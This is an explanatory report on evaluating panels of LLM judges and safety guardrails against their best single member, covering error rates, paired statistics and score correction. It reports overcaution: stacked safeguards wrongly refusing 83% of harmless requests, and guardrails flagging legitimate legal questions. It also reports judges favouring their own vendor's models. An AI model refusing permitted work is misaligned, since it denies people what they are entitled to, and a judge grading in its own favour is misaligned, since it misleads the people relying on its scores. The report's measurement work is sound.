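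Many juries included the model that wrote the query. The researchers also analysed each model's queries separately, with and without its own vote. CodeLlama 34B, the weakest of the six, had a J of about 0 when judging its own queries, which is no better than guessing. A jury that did well across all 492 queries could still do badly on those from one model, so a company that uses one model to write code should test its jury on that model's output.

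### AILuminate's confidential panel

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry and academic association, that grades chatbots on 12 kinds of harm. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains that the benchmark uses a panel of judges because a single judge might favour systems from its own developer. The panel includes guardrail models trained further for the benchmark and general language models with specially written prompts. MLCommons keeps the panel's members and the rule for combining their verdicts secret so that a developer can't use the same panel to filter a chatbot's responses and get a perfect grade.

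Ghosh and colleagues considered several ways to combine the judges' verdicts and chose the one that passed violating responses least often and gave the most repeatable results. It also has a high rate of false alarms, so they expect the panel to report more violations than there are. Their grades compare each chatbot with a reference system judged by the same panel, which should offset much of this bias. The uncertainty can span more than one grade.

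The selection shows that the chosen rule missed fewer harms than the other rules, but not that the panel was better than its best member at the same false positive rate. Each member had an adjustable threshold, so a single member could also have missed fewer harms by flagging more. Neither Ghosh and colleagues' account of the evaluator nor MLCommons's current description of the benchmark, which mentions a "tuned ensemble", compares the panel with its best member at the same false positive rate. MLCommons does not appear to have published such a comparison for this panel.

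MLCommons has published error rates for a different evaluator, the judge in its draft benchmark for jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules). That judge passed 17.1% of violating responses and flagged 29.7% of acceptable ones. These rates can't be compared with the AILuminate panel's, because the judge and the responses both differ. MLCommons changed evaluators partly because it had designed the AILuminate panel for chatbots that mostly give acceptable answers, and chatbots under attack may not. At the newer judge's error rates, 10,000 responses containing 100 violations would produce about 83 correct flags and 2,940 false ones. If half the responses were violations, most flags would be correct.

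The full jailbreak benchmark followed in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) publishes the evaluator's error rates, which remain above target, but discloses the evaluator's component models, thresholds and combination rules only to authorised reviewers. Outsiders therefore can't check whether one component alone would do as well as the combination.

### Few studies test a panel of guardrails against its best member

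Most guardrail benchmarks test models one at a time, as Kang and colleagues did with 19 of them. The few studies that combine models for safety decisions usually leave out part of the comparison.

*CRADLE Bench* (2025) comes closest. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled posts for signs of a mental health crisis, such as abuse or suicidal thoughts. Their majority vote matched the clinicians' full set of labels on 84.5% of posts and beat the best single model on every measure. On the 4.3% of posts where all three disagreed, the panel used Claude's answer because Claude had done well alone. The result is evidence that a panel can beat its best member on a safety task. But a missed suicide risk and a needless warning both count as a failure to match, so the match rate doesn't show which error became rarer. The similar study of replies to users with signs of psychosis, described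 earlier, found that the panel did slightly worse than its best member.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) has a better design, although its models answer medical questions and don't act as guardrails. It compares each majority vote with the panel's best member under each test condition, and labels which wrong answers are dangerous. The votes come from answers the models had already given, so the comparison required no extra runs. Anyone who has stored the verdicts of several guardrails could do the same, comparing the combined verdict with the best single guardrail at the same false positive rate.

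### Different harms, languages and harmless requests

A guardrail can barely detect one type of harm even when its average across all harms is good. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 70% of harmful items about cybersecurity but only 7.5% of those about insecure or biased code. WildGuard had the highest sensitivity on social media, while Granite Guardian 3B did better on finance and education. A panel could benefit from these differences, but its report has to give the rates of missed harms and false alarms for each type of harm.

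Sensitivity alone would mislead here too, because it doesn't count false alarms. Llama Guard 2 caught 87% of harmful items about law, more than any other guardrail, but its F1 of 62.2 implies that only about 49% of the legal items it flagged were harmful. The benchmark pairs harmful items with harmless versions of them. On a set that is half harmful, a guardrail that flagged everything would have a higher F1, 66.7. If a panel blocks whatever any member flags, one such member could block most legitimate legal questions.

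Results need to be reported separately for each language for the same reason. According to MLCommons's paper on its draft jailbreak benchmark, many safety mechanisms rely mainly on English data. Guardrails from different companies may therefore share a weakness in other languages, and a panel that improves by several points in English could show no improvement in Hindi.

False positive rates also depend on which harmless requests a team tests. A question about how to kill a process on a computer is harder for a guardrail than a request for a recipe. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes XSTest and OR-Bench as two collections of harmless requests for measuring over-refusal. In *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails had F1 scores of 0.986 and 0.640 on two sets meant to measure how well guardrails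 allow legitimate use.

Combining guardrails can cause more false alarms than their separate error rates suggest. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around one chatbot, with each adjustable one set to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. The full stack wrongly refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% predicted from measuring each safeguard alone. A panel therefore needs to be tested as a whole. The 1% block rate also did not hold on other harmless requests, so a team should match false positive rates on requests like those its users send.

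Showing that a panel has a very low false positive rate requires many harmless test items. By the rule of three described earlier, a panel that blocks none of 300 harmless requests could still have a true false positive rate of about 1%. In the example of 10,000 requests, that would mean 99 needless refusals. Even a large fixed test set doesn't measure how well a panel resists people who keep changing their requests until one gets through.

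### What medical tests have to report

Medical researchers have a checklist for reporting how well a diagnostic test detects a disease. STARD 2015 (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy Studies) has 30 items, and several apply directly to guardrails:

| STARD asks for | For a panel of guardrails |
|---|---|
| How the researchers selected participants | Where the requests came from and how the team sampled them |
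| The test and the reference standard, in enough detail to repeat them | Model versions, prompts, combination rule and labelling instructions |
| Cut-offs, and whether the researchers set them in advance | Each member's threshold and the number of flags needed to block |
| Whether people assessing one result knew the other | Whether labellers saw the guardrails' verdicts |
| How the analysis handled missing and unclear results | What happens when a member fails or refuses to answer |
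| A table of test results against the reference standard | Counts of harmful and harmless items that the panel blocked and passed |
| Accuracy estimates with confidence intervals | Sensitivity and false positive rate, each with an interval |

The STARD checklist covers reporting and doesn't require matched false positive rates, so a study can follow all of it and still compare a lenient guardrail with a strict panel. A team should provide the table of counts for both the panel and the single guardrail on the same items, with the guardrail's threshold set to match the panel's false positive rate.

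*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports much of this for its automatic evaluator, which decides whether a jailbreak has worked. It gives false positive and false negative rates for each subject area, with the number of items behind each rate and a 95% interval. Its researchers also rechecked the labels on all 84 responses where the evaluator and the first human label disagreed. The reviewers didn't know either verdict, and they changed 18 labels. All 18 changes favoured the evaluator, but no other result was possible because the audit covered only disagreements.

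## How much of the difference is chance

A confidence interval shows how far a panel's measured gain might move if a team repeated its test. The repeat could use new items, new human raters, fresh calls to the same judges, a reworded prompt, a newer version of a model or different panel members. An interval covers only the changes included in its calculation, so two correct intervals for the same gain can have different widths.

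### What an interval covers

*New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two meanings of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because another draw of questions could have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

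A team that wants to know how its panel will do on next month's answers needs the interval for generalized accuracy. That interval still leaves out several sources of variation:

| What could change in a repeat | Interval for this benchmark | Interval for similar items |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation between calls | covered | covered |
| Choice of items | not covered | covered |
| Human raters | not covered | covers separate slips, not shared habits |
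| Prompt wording | not covered | not covered |
| Model version | not covered | not covered |
| Choice of panel members | not covered | not covered |

Variation that neither interval covers can be large. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a model of the same type as Perplexity's Decider. Adding a fixed instruction to Jev's questions raised its accuracy by 10.7 points on chemistry answers and 1.0 point on health advice. The same instruction raised the Decider's accuracy by 3.4 points on chemistry answers and lowered it by 7.6 points on health advice.

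The rule for turning ratings into labels also affected the size of the gap. On essays by language learners, Gemini beat Jev by 16.4 points, with a 90% interval whose upper limit was 18.3. When Rao and Callison-Burch rounded half-way ratings down instead of up, Gemini's lead grew to 28.4 points, far above that limit.

Changes in model version are harder to check. Most of the study's requests used model names without a date, and some runs came eight days after the others, so a supplier could have updated a model in between. A team can record exact versions where suppliers offer them. It has to repeat the whole comparison with other prompts or panels to learn how much the prompt or the choice of judges matters, and report the range of gains.

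### A panel that leads by two points

Suppose a panel and its best member judge the same 500 items (the numbers are invented):

| | Panel right | Panel wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best member right | 375 | 25 |
| Best member wrong | 35 | 65 |

The best member is 80% accurate and the panel 82%. With 35 rescues and 25 cases of damage, the gain is 2.0 points.

Many reports would give each accuracy its own 95% interval, here 76.5% to 83.5% for the best member and 78.6% to 85.4% for the panel. The overlap between these intervals doesn't settle whether the panel is better. Each interval allows for the chance that the team drew unusually easy or hard items, but the panel and its best member judged the same items, so most of that luck cancels out when the team subtracts one accuracy from the other.

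A paired comparison uses the difference on each item, which is +1 for a rescue, −1 for damage and 0 otherwise. Its standard error is

√((share of items with different outcomes − gain²) / number of items)

which is √((0.12 − 0.02²) / 500), or 1.55 points. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −1.0 to +5.0 points. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of items would give −2.9 to +6.9.

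Both methods leave the question open in this case, but they can disagree. If the panel corrected 30 of the single judge's errors and got 10 items wrong that the judge had right, it would score 84% against the judge's 80%. The separate intervals would overlap (80.8% to 87.2% for the panel and 76.5% to 83.5% for the judge), but the paired interval for the difference would run from +1.5 to +6.5 percentage points, which is clear evidence of a gain.

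McNemar's test uses only the 60 items on which either the panel or its best member was right and the other was wrong. If the two were equally accurate, each of these items would be equally likely to favour either of them, and a split at least as uneven as 35 to 25 would happen about 25% of the time. This is the exact test's p-value. The common mid-p adjustment, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 0.20. Either way, the result is weak evidence that the panel is more accurate and doesn't rule out that it is slightly less accurate.

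Paired tests are old, but reports on language models long omitted them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, described a practice of printing the highest score in bold, often without testing whether chance could explain the lead. Miller recommended reporting the paired difference between two models, its standard error and the correlation between their scores.

More recent advice concerns small tests. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 items and recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test for paired yes-or-no data. For the interval, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price method, which adds one imaginary rescue and one imaginary case of damage before calculating. With 500 items this barely matters, giving −1.1 to +5.1 in the example.

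The choice of method matters much more when there are few items. Arawjo repeatedly drew 20 items from a set of 120 on which eight prompts had known scores. The ordinary bootstrap estimates uncertainty by redrawing the items many times. Its intervals should have contained the true difference between two prompts 95% of the time, but they did so only 88% of the time. The prompt with the highest score on the 20 items was not the best one available 43% of the time.

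### How many items would settle it

Miller gives a formula for the number of items a test needs. For yes-or-no verdicts, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of items with different outcomes − gain²) / gain²

In the worked example, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points at the 5% significance level requires 7.85 × (0.12 − 0.0004) / 0.0004, or about 2,350 items. With 500 items, the team had only about a 25% chance. A measured gain must be at least about 3 points to be significant at that sample size, so any significant gain would overstate a true 2-point gain by about half or more.

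The number depends heavily on the gain and on how often the panel and the single judge differ:

| Items on which only one is right | True gain of 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4,700 | 1,170 | 180 |
| 12% | 9,410 | 2,350 | 370 |
| 24% | 18,830 | 4,700 | 750 |

Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. Several of the gains reported so far over the best member were well under 1 point, and a team would need a very large test to confirm one of those. The team can estimate the rate of disagreement from a pilot, but it should then fix the number of items before the main test. If it keeps adding items and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, it will find too many false gains.

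Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions if two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The calculation cuts the variance by a third, but by the paper's formula, a correlation of 0.5 halves it, so the answer should be about 730. A minimum of 1,000 is still sensible as a rough guide, but it would be too low for the 2-point gain above.

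Running both set-ups several times on each item and averaging their right-or-wrong scores also narrows the interval. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Averaging measures the original judge more precisely, unlike repeated sampling, which creates a new judge by having the calls vote on a verdict.

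Extra calls reduce only the variation that comes from a judge's inconsistency. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered a repeated table question more consistently than a repeated logic question, but their scores varied more from one table question to the next. Extra calls would therefore help more with the logic questions, and extra questions would help more with the tables.

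Judges can be inconsistent enough for this to matter. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran the LLM judge Luna twice on 82 judgments, 11 of its verdicts (13%) changed. At that rate, two runs of the same judge on 500 yes-or-no items would produce about 67 rescues and cases of damage in total, slightly more than the 60 in the worked example.

### When items share a document

The formulas above assume that items are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or apply several criteria to one answer. If a judge misreads the passage, it may get all of those questions wrong, so five questions about one passage provide less information than five questions about five different passages.

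Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without allowing for such clusters:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading tests) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (maths problems in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

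On DROP, the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

For clusters of equal size, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation between their differences. Suppose the 500 items in the worked example came from 100 documents, with five items each, and ρ was 0.25. The factor would be 2, the interval would widen to between −2.3 and +6.3, and the team would need about 4,700 items for an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

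A team can get the interval by resampling clusters. It draws 100 documents at random from its 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all the verdicts of both the panel and the single judge on each document it draws. It then calculates the gain and repeats the procedure 10,000 times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results.

Treating judgments of the same item as independent can make a chance difference look significant. On 600 judgments of dialogue turns, a test that did this gave Gemini a significant lead over Jev (p = 0.032). The 600 judgments covered only 75 turns, with eight judgments on each. Gemini did better on 25 turns, Jev on 17, and they tied on 33, so comparing them by turn gives p = 0.28.

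Clusters can also sit inside larger clusters. Rao and Callison-Burch also resampled whole prompts, questions or conversations instead of single answers, because several answers in their study responded to the same prompt. This widened nine of the 12 intervals. One lead over Jev was no longer significant, and one of Jev's own leads became significant. These intervals are rough because they rest on only 12 to 45 groups.

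Another option is a mixed model, a regression that gives each document or question its own difficulty and treats those difficulties as random draws. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses one to account for repeated runs of the same prompt. NIST tried mixed models on results from 22 language models and got similar accuracy estimates with narrower intervals. Mixed models require more assumptions than resampling, so the narrower intervals are reliable only to the extent that the model fits the data. Their difficulty estimates can also help identify questions worth rechecking.

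### Correcting for many comparisons

A team that tests one panel that is no better than the single judge has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference by luck. If the team runs 27 independent tests of this kind, it has a 75% chance of finding at least one.

Holm's correction controls this risk. The team sorts its p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, the team raises it to match. With three tests and p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, the corrected values are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.06, so only the first remains significant. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev with three LLM judges on nine sets of items. Eight of the 27 differences had 95% intervals that excluded zero, and four remained significant after Holm's correction.

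Dunnett's test corrects for multiple comparisons when several candidates are compared with one baseline, such as ten panels with the same single judge. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses it to compare language models with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on yes-or-no questions about 200 papers. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Holm's because it limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results, not the chance of having any. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* applies it to the main tests and labels the other tests exploratory.

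A team should choose its main tests before it sees the results, since it could otherwise drop tests from the list until its favourite panel passed. Correcting p-values also doesn't correct the estimated size of the winning panel's gain, which still has to be measured on the separate test items described earlier.

### No significant difference is not equality

*Beyond State-of-the-Art* found no evidence of a difference between Gemini and four of the other models. As with the cheaper panels discussed earlier, this alone doesn't show that the models are equal. A difference of several points is still plausible if the interval for the difference runs from −10 to +10 points, but unlikely if it runs from −1 to +1.

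A claim of equality within a margin set beforehand requires the 90% interval for the difference to fit inside that margin. This corresponds to two tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. In the worked example, the 90% interval runs from −0.5 to +4.5 points, so the panel and its best member would count as equal within 5 points but not within 3. If the two were truly equal overall but still differed on 12% of items, the team would need about 2,570 items for an 80% chance of showing equality within 2 points.

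A team that wants a panel to save money needs to check only the lower end of the interval. In the example, the panel is probably no more than half a point worse than its best member. That is good enough if the team decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 2 points, even though the data don't show that the panel is better.

Rao and Callison-Burch used a margin of 5 points and found that 8 of Jev's 27 comparisons fell inside it, while 11 were inconclusive. They disclose that they chose the margin after seeing the data, and they list the smallest margin each comparison would support, so readers can apply their own. At 7.5 points, 21 of the 27 would count as equal, including three in which the judges differed significantly.

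The two findings are compatible, because a difference can be real and still too small to matter. But a fixed margin is lenient when accuracy is low. On the learner essays, Jev scored 13.4% and Luna 14.1%, so they easily counted as equal, even though both were far below the 51.4% that human raters scored when compared with one another.

### Nine sets of items and three juries

Rao and Callison-Burch's study is a good model for a test of panels, though panels were only a small part of it. The researchers gave every judge the same 5,003 judgments to make, spread over nine sets from seven benchmarks. They fixed the criteria in advance, drew new samples with a recorded random seed and released every verdict. For each comparison, they resampled whole texts 10,000 times. When they later added the Decider, they wrote down the claims they would check and the thresholds about two and a half hours before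 its first run.

They combined the stored verdicts into three juries. One took the median of the three LLM judges' ratings, or the majority on yes-or-no items. The other two added Jev and differed only in whether they took the lower or the upper of the two middle ratings. These are the results for the first jury against the most accurate single judge on each set, with Jev included among the candidates:

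| Set | Texts | Best single judge | Jury minus best judge, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 121 | 81.0% | −2.8 (−5.4 to −0.1) |
| Health advice | 200 | 79.6% | −2.2 (−4.7 to +0.2) |
| Learner essays | 258 | 29.9% | −12.8 (−14.8 to −10.7) |
| Dialogue turns | 75 | 65.3% | −0.2 (−3.0 to +2.5) |
| Whole dialogues | 25 | 60.5% | −3.1 (−7.4 to +1.7) |
| Assistant replies | 90 | 54.4% | −8.0 (−12.1 to −4.0) |
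| Long answers | 120 | 71.5% | −2.0 (−5.1 to +1.1) |
| Replies, Topical-Chat | 72 | 70.9% | 0.0 (−2.5 to +2.5) |
| Replies, PersonaChat | 60 | 74.6% | −0.7 (−2.7 to +1.3) |

The jury was significantly worse on three sets, and none of the three juries had an interval entirely above zero on any set. The largest gain by any jury was 1.0 point on the PersonaChat replies, with an interval from −2.3 to +4.3.

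The intervals are more informative than the lack of significance. For the first jury, no interval extends above +2.5 points, so a large gain over the best judge is unlikely on any of these sets. This is slightly less certain because the researchers picked the best judge on the same items, which favours that judge, and because Arawjo's simulations suggest that bootstrap intervals may be too narrow for the smaller sets, especially the 25 dialogues.

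The study also shows why agreement on errors needs a chance baseline. The LLM judges repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors, but judges that all tend to rate low will often give the same wrong answer even if their errors are otherwise independent. For each error, Rao and Callison-Burch therefore counted how often each LLM judge gave that same answer on other texts with the same criterion and the same correct label. If the errors were independent, the judges would have repeated 50.3% of them. About half of the 96.0% is thus what we would expect from the judges' general habits, and the rest is evidence that they fail on the same texts. Disputed labels may explain some of the rest, because the human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 errors that had several ratings.

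A second kind of baseline tests whether the judges are more accurate than a rule that ignores the reply. On the assistant replies, always giving the most common rating for each criterion matched 60.0% of the labels. All five judges in the main analysis (the three LLM judges and two versions of Jev) did worse, at 39.2% to 54.6%, and the gap was significant for four of them. Jev's 10.2-point lead over Luna on this set remained significant after Holm's correction, even though both scored below the baseline.

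The rule had some advantage because the researchers chose its ratings using the labels it was scored on. It also doesn't distinguish good replies from bad ones, and its kappa is zero. But a team that reports only accuracy should include such a rule as a comparison, because a panel could beat its best member by several points and still score below the rule.

### The smallest acceptable results table

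A results table for a panel should let readers recalculate the paired test and see both kinds of error. The table below completes the worked example, assuming that 100 of the 500 items are truly bad and that each item comes from a different document. Above the table, the team should name the panel's best member and say how they chose that member, how many panels they tried, and which prompts and model versions they held fixed.

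| | Best member | Panel | Panel minus best member (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 500 items | 80.0% | 82.0% | +2.0 points (−1.0 to +5.0) |
| Sensitivity, 100 bad items | 70.0% | 76.0% | +6.0 points (−3.1 to +15.1) |
| False positive rate, 400 acceptable items | 17.5% | 16.5% | −1.0 point (−4.0 to +2.0) |
| Items only this one got right | 25 | 35 | McNemar's test, mid-p = 0.20 |
| Items both got wrong | 65 | 65 | – |
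| Calls per item | 3 | 3 | 0 |

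## Whether better verdicts give better scores and rankings

Most teams use LLM judges to score or rank systems, and few people read the individual verdicts. For these teams, a panel with more accurate verdicts is worth its cost only if it produces more accurate scores, a more accurate ranking, or equally precise scores from fewer human labels.

### How a judge's errors change a score

A benchmark score is usually the share of a system's answers that are correct. Sensitivity here therefore means the share of correct answers that a judge passes, and specificity means the share of wrong answers that it fails. (With guardrails, sensitivity referred to harmful items.)

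Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. It passes 90% of a system's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so a system that is right half the time scores 0.9 × 50% + 0.2 × 50% = 55%. A panel with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% comes closer to the truth:

| True score | Judge's score | Panel's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 52.5% |
| 60% | 62% | 61% |
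| 90% | 83% | 86.5% |

The 10-point gap between the two weaker systems shrinks to 7 points with the judge and 8.5 with the panel. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The order of the systems is the same in every column. If a judge's error rates are the same for every system, better verdicts can't improve the ranking when there are enough items, but they do reduce the number of items needed. For an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gap with separate items for each system, a team needs about 385 items per system with perfect verdicts, 530 with the panel and 775 with the judge. Extra items cost little if only a judge has to grade them.

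*Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) scored clinical AI agents with two judges that matched clinicians' labels 86.5% and 83.0% of the time. Switching judges changed some scores, but the leading model stayed the same on every main measure. This test is limited because only two of the six measures depended on the judges.

### When a judge treats systems differently

A judge can rank systems in the wrong order when its error rates differ between them. Suppose System A answers 50% of questions correctly and System B 60%. The judge, which comes from A's vendor, passes 90% of correct answers from either system, but it passes 40% of A's wrong answers and only 20% of B's. A then scores 65% and B 62%, so the weaker system ranks first.

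A panel can dilute this bias. If the team adds two judges with the same basic error rates but no bias toward any system, and averages the three judges' scores, A gets 58.3% and B gets 62%. This restores the correct order, however much the judges' errors overlap. But if the vendors of A and B each have a judge on the panel, a third system whose vendor has none is at a disadvantage.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, found a possible real case. Four models answered 50 medical conversations in which the second half of the user's last message was missing. The table shows how often each model gave a confident answer when it should have acknowledged the gap, so lower is better. The last column is an average calculated from the published rates:

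| Model | GPT-5.5 as the only judge | Judges from the other three vendors | All four judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% | 26% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% | 32% |

GPT-5.5 came second when it judged itself and third when the panel judged it, partly because GPT-5.5 was lenient with every model. Adjusting for this leniency cut its apparent favouritism from 16 points to 11, which was not significant on its own. Across all four models, the tendency to favour the judge's own vendor was just significant (p = 0.04).

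The panel's ranking stayed the same whichever judge Afrasyab removed. However, GPT-5.5 and Grok were less than 4 points apart on 50 prompts, so their true order is uncertain. Only the GPT-5.5 judge ranked GPT-5.5 ahead of Grok, so a single judge from another vendor would also have avoided that reversal.

A ranking can be stable even when the scores are wrong. On a sample of 50 responses, the four judges approved 76% on average, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. Agreement with the stricter clinician, measured by kappa, was 0.39 when three of the four judges had to approve, 0.56 when all four had to, and 0.55 for Grok alone. These differences could easily be due to chance.

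Favouritism doesn't appear in every study. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) found that judges raised the scores of models from their own vendor by at most 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and all the intervals included zero. The judges had the experts' diagnosis for comparison, which may have left less room for favouritism.

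Verga and colleagues measured more directly how judges' errors vary between systems. For each system, they subtracted the accuracy that humans gave it from the accuracy that each judge gave it. On questions that required several searches, these differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 for their panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the member with the largest spread. Every other member also had a larger spread than the panel. This is stronger evidence for panels than a small gain in item accuracy, because errors distort a ranking when they differ between systems.

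A judge's errors can also differ between systems even if it favours none of them. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions by answering them itself, and gets 80 right. System C gets the same 80 right plus five more, and System D gets the same 80 right plus ten more. The judge agrees with C on 95 questions (80 that both got right and 15 that both got wrong) and with D on 90. D is the better system but scores lower, because the judge marks D's answer wrong whenever D is right and the judge is not.

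Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that this kind of judge completely reverses the ranking of systems that correctly answer every question it answers correctly. Real models miss some of the questions the judge gets right, but when Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, supplied the answer key for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the order of the ten leading models still changed greatly. A panel whose members share most of their errors would have the same problem.

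### Correcting a score

A team that knows a judge's error rates can work backwards from the observed score:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For System B, the formula gives (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 60%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

The error rates have to be right for each system. If the team corrects System A's score using the judge's usual specificity of 80%, the formula turns 65% into 64%, which is still ahead of B. Using the judge's specificity on A's answers, which is 60%, the formula gives the true 50%. A team that suspects favouritism therefore needs human labels for answers from every system.

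Those labels are a sample, so the error rates are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, build intervals that include this uncertainty. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate on n judged answers, t is the corrected rate, a is the sensitivity and b is the specificity. People labelled m₁ answers as correct and m₀ as wrong. The published method also adds a few imaginary verdicts to make the intervals more reliable in small samples.

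For System B, with 1,000 judged answers and 100 human labels of each kind, the corrected score is 60% ± 8.0 points. The uncorrected score of 62% ± 3.0 points has a narrower interval only because it ignores the judge's errors. Even with unlimited judged answers, the corrected interval would be ± 6.7 points, so most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, then collecting more labels for whichever kind of answer would narrow the interval most.

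In one study's simulations, 95% intervals around uncorrected scores almost never contained the true score, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The study also estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots to its rivals, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The corrected intervals were reliable but averaged 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate similar systems.

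### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the score without estimating sensitivity and specificity. The judge grades a large set of answers and a small random sample that people also label. The team subtracts the judge's average verdict on the small sample from the human average, then adds the difference to the judge's score on the large set. For example, suppose the judge passes 62% of 10,000 answers. If it passes 61% of the small sample and people pass 59%, the estimate is 62 − 2 = 60%. The method also works with graded scores.

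A tuned version mixes this estimate with the plain average of the human labels, in the proportion that minimises the variance. The table compares the methods for System B, with 200 randomly chosen human labels and another 10,000 answers that only the judge or panel grades. It shows the half-width of the 95% interval in percentage points:

| | Single judge | Slightly better panel | Much better panel |
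|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 90%, 80% | 91%, 82% | 95%, 90% |
| Accuracy on System B | 86% | 87.4% | 93% |
| Human labels alone | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Error-rate correction | 6.9 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.3 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Tuned version | 4.9 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

With the single judge, correcting for the judge's error rates does no better than ignoring the judge and averaging the human labels. Lee and colleagues show that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before this correction can beat human labels alone.

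Prediction-powered inference is more precise in this example. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, another ICML 2026 paper, finds that this is often but not always true. But prediction-powered inference needs labelled answers that resemble the ones being scored. Suppose the team reuses labels from an older system that was right only 30% of the time. The judge overstates that system's score by 11 points, so the team subtracts 11 from B's 62% and gets 51%. The error-rate correction would still give 60%, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same for both systems.

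Once a team corrects its single judge for bias, a panel is better only if it gives a narrower interval with the same number of human labels. The slightly better panel narrows the tuned interval from 4.9 to 4.6 points, which the single judge could match with about 18 more labels. A three-member panel would need roughly 20,000 extra calls to save those labels. The much better panel would save about 160 labels per system, which could easily justify its cost if experts do the labelling.

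### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on these savings when answers are scored as right or wrong. Suppose a judge's verdicts on a system's answers are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the answers themselves are. Then no unbiased method that combines the verdicts with human labels can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge grades.

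The saving in human labels depends on the correlation, r, between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − r²), and under the theorem's condition r² is at most 0.5. For example, if a system is right 90% of the time and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, r² is 0.39, so 100 labels can replace at most 164. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

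Combining judges doesn't by itself avoid the limit. The theorem applies to any source of right-or-wrong verdicts, including a panel's majority vote, and Dorner and colleagues apply it to majority votes by crowd workers. A panel could instead report a graded score, such as the share of members that pass an answer. A second theorem gives the same factor of two for graded scores with prediction-powered inference, under a similar condition on accuracy.

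A panel can exceed the twofold limit only if it judges more accurately than the system answers. If it makes half as many errors as the system, the limit rises to fourfold. For the system that is 90% accurate, 100 labels combined with verdicts from a panel with 95% sensitivity and specificity would give an estimate about as precise as 250 labels alone. A single judge with the same accuracy would give the same gain. Exceeding the limit is easier when judging is simpler than answering, for instance because the judge has a reference answer.

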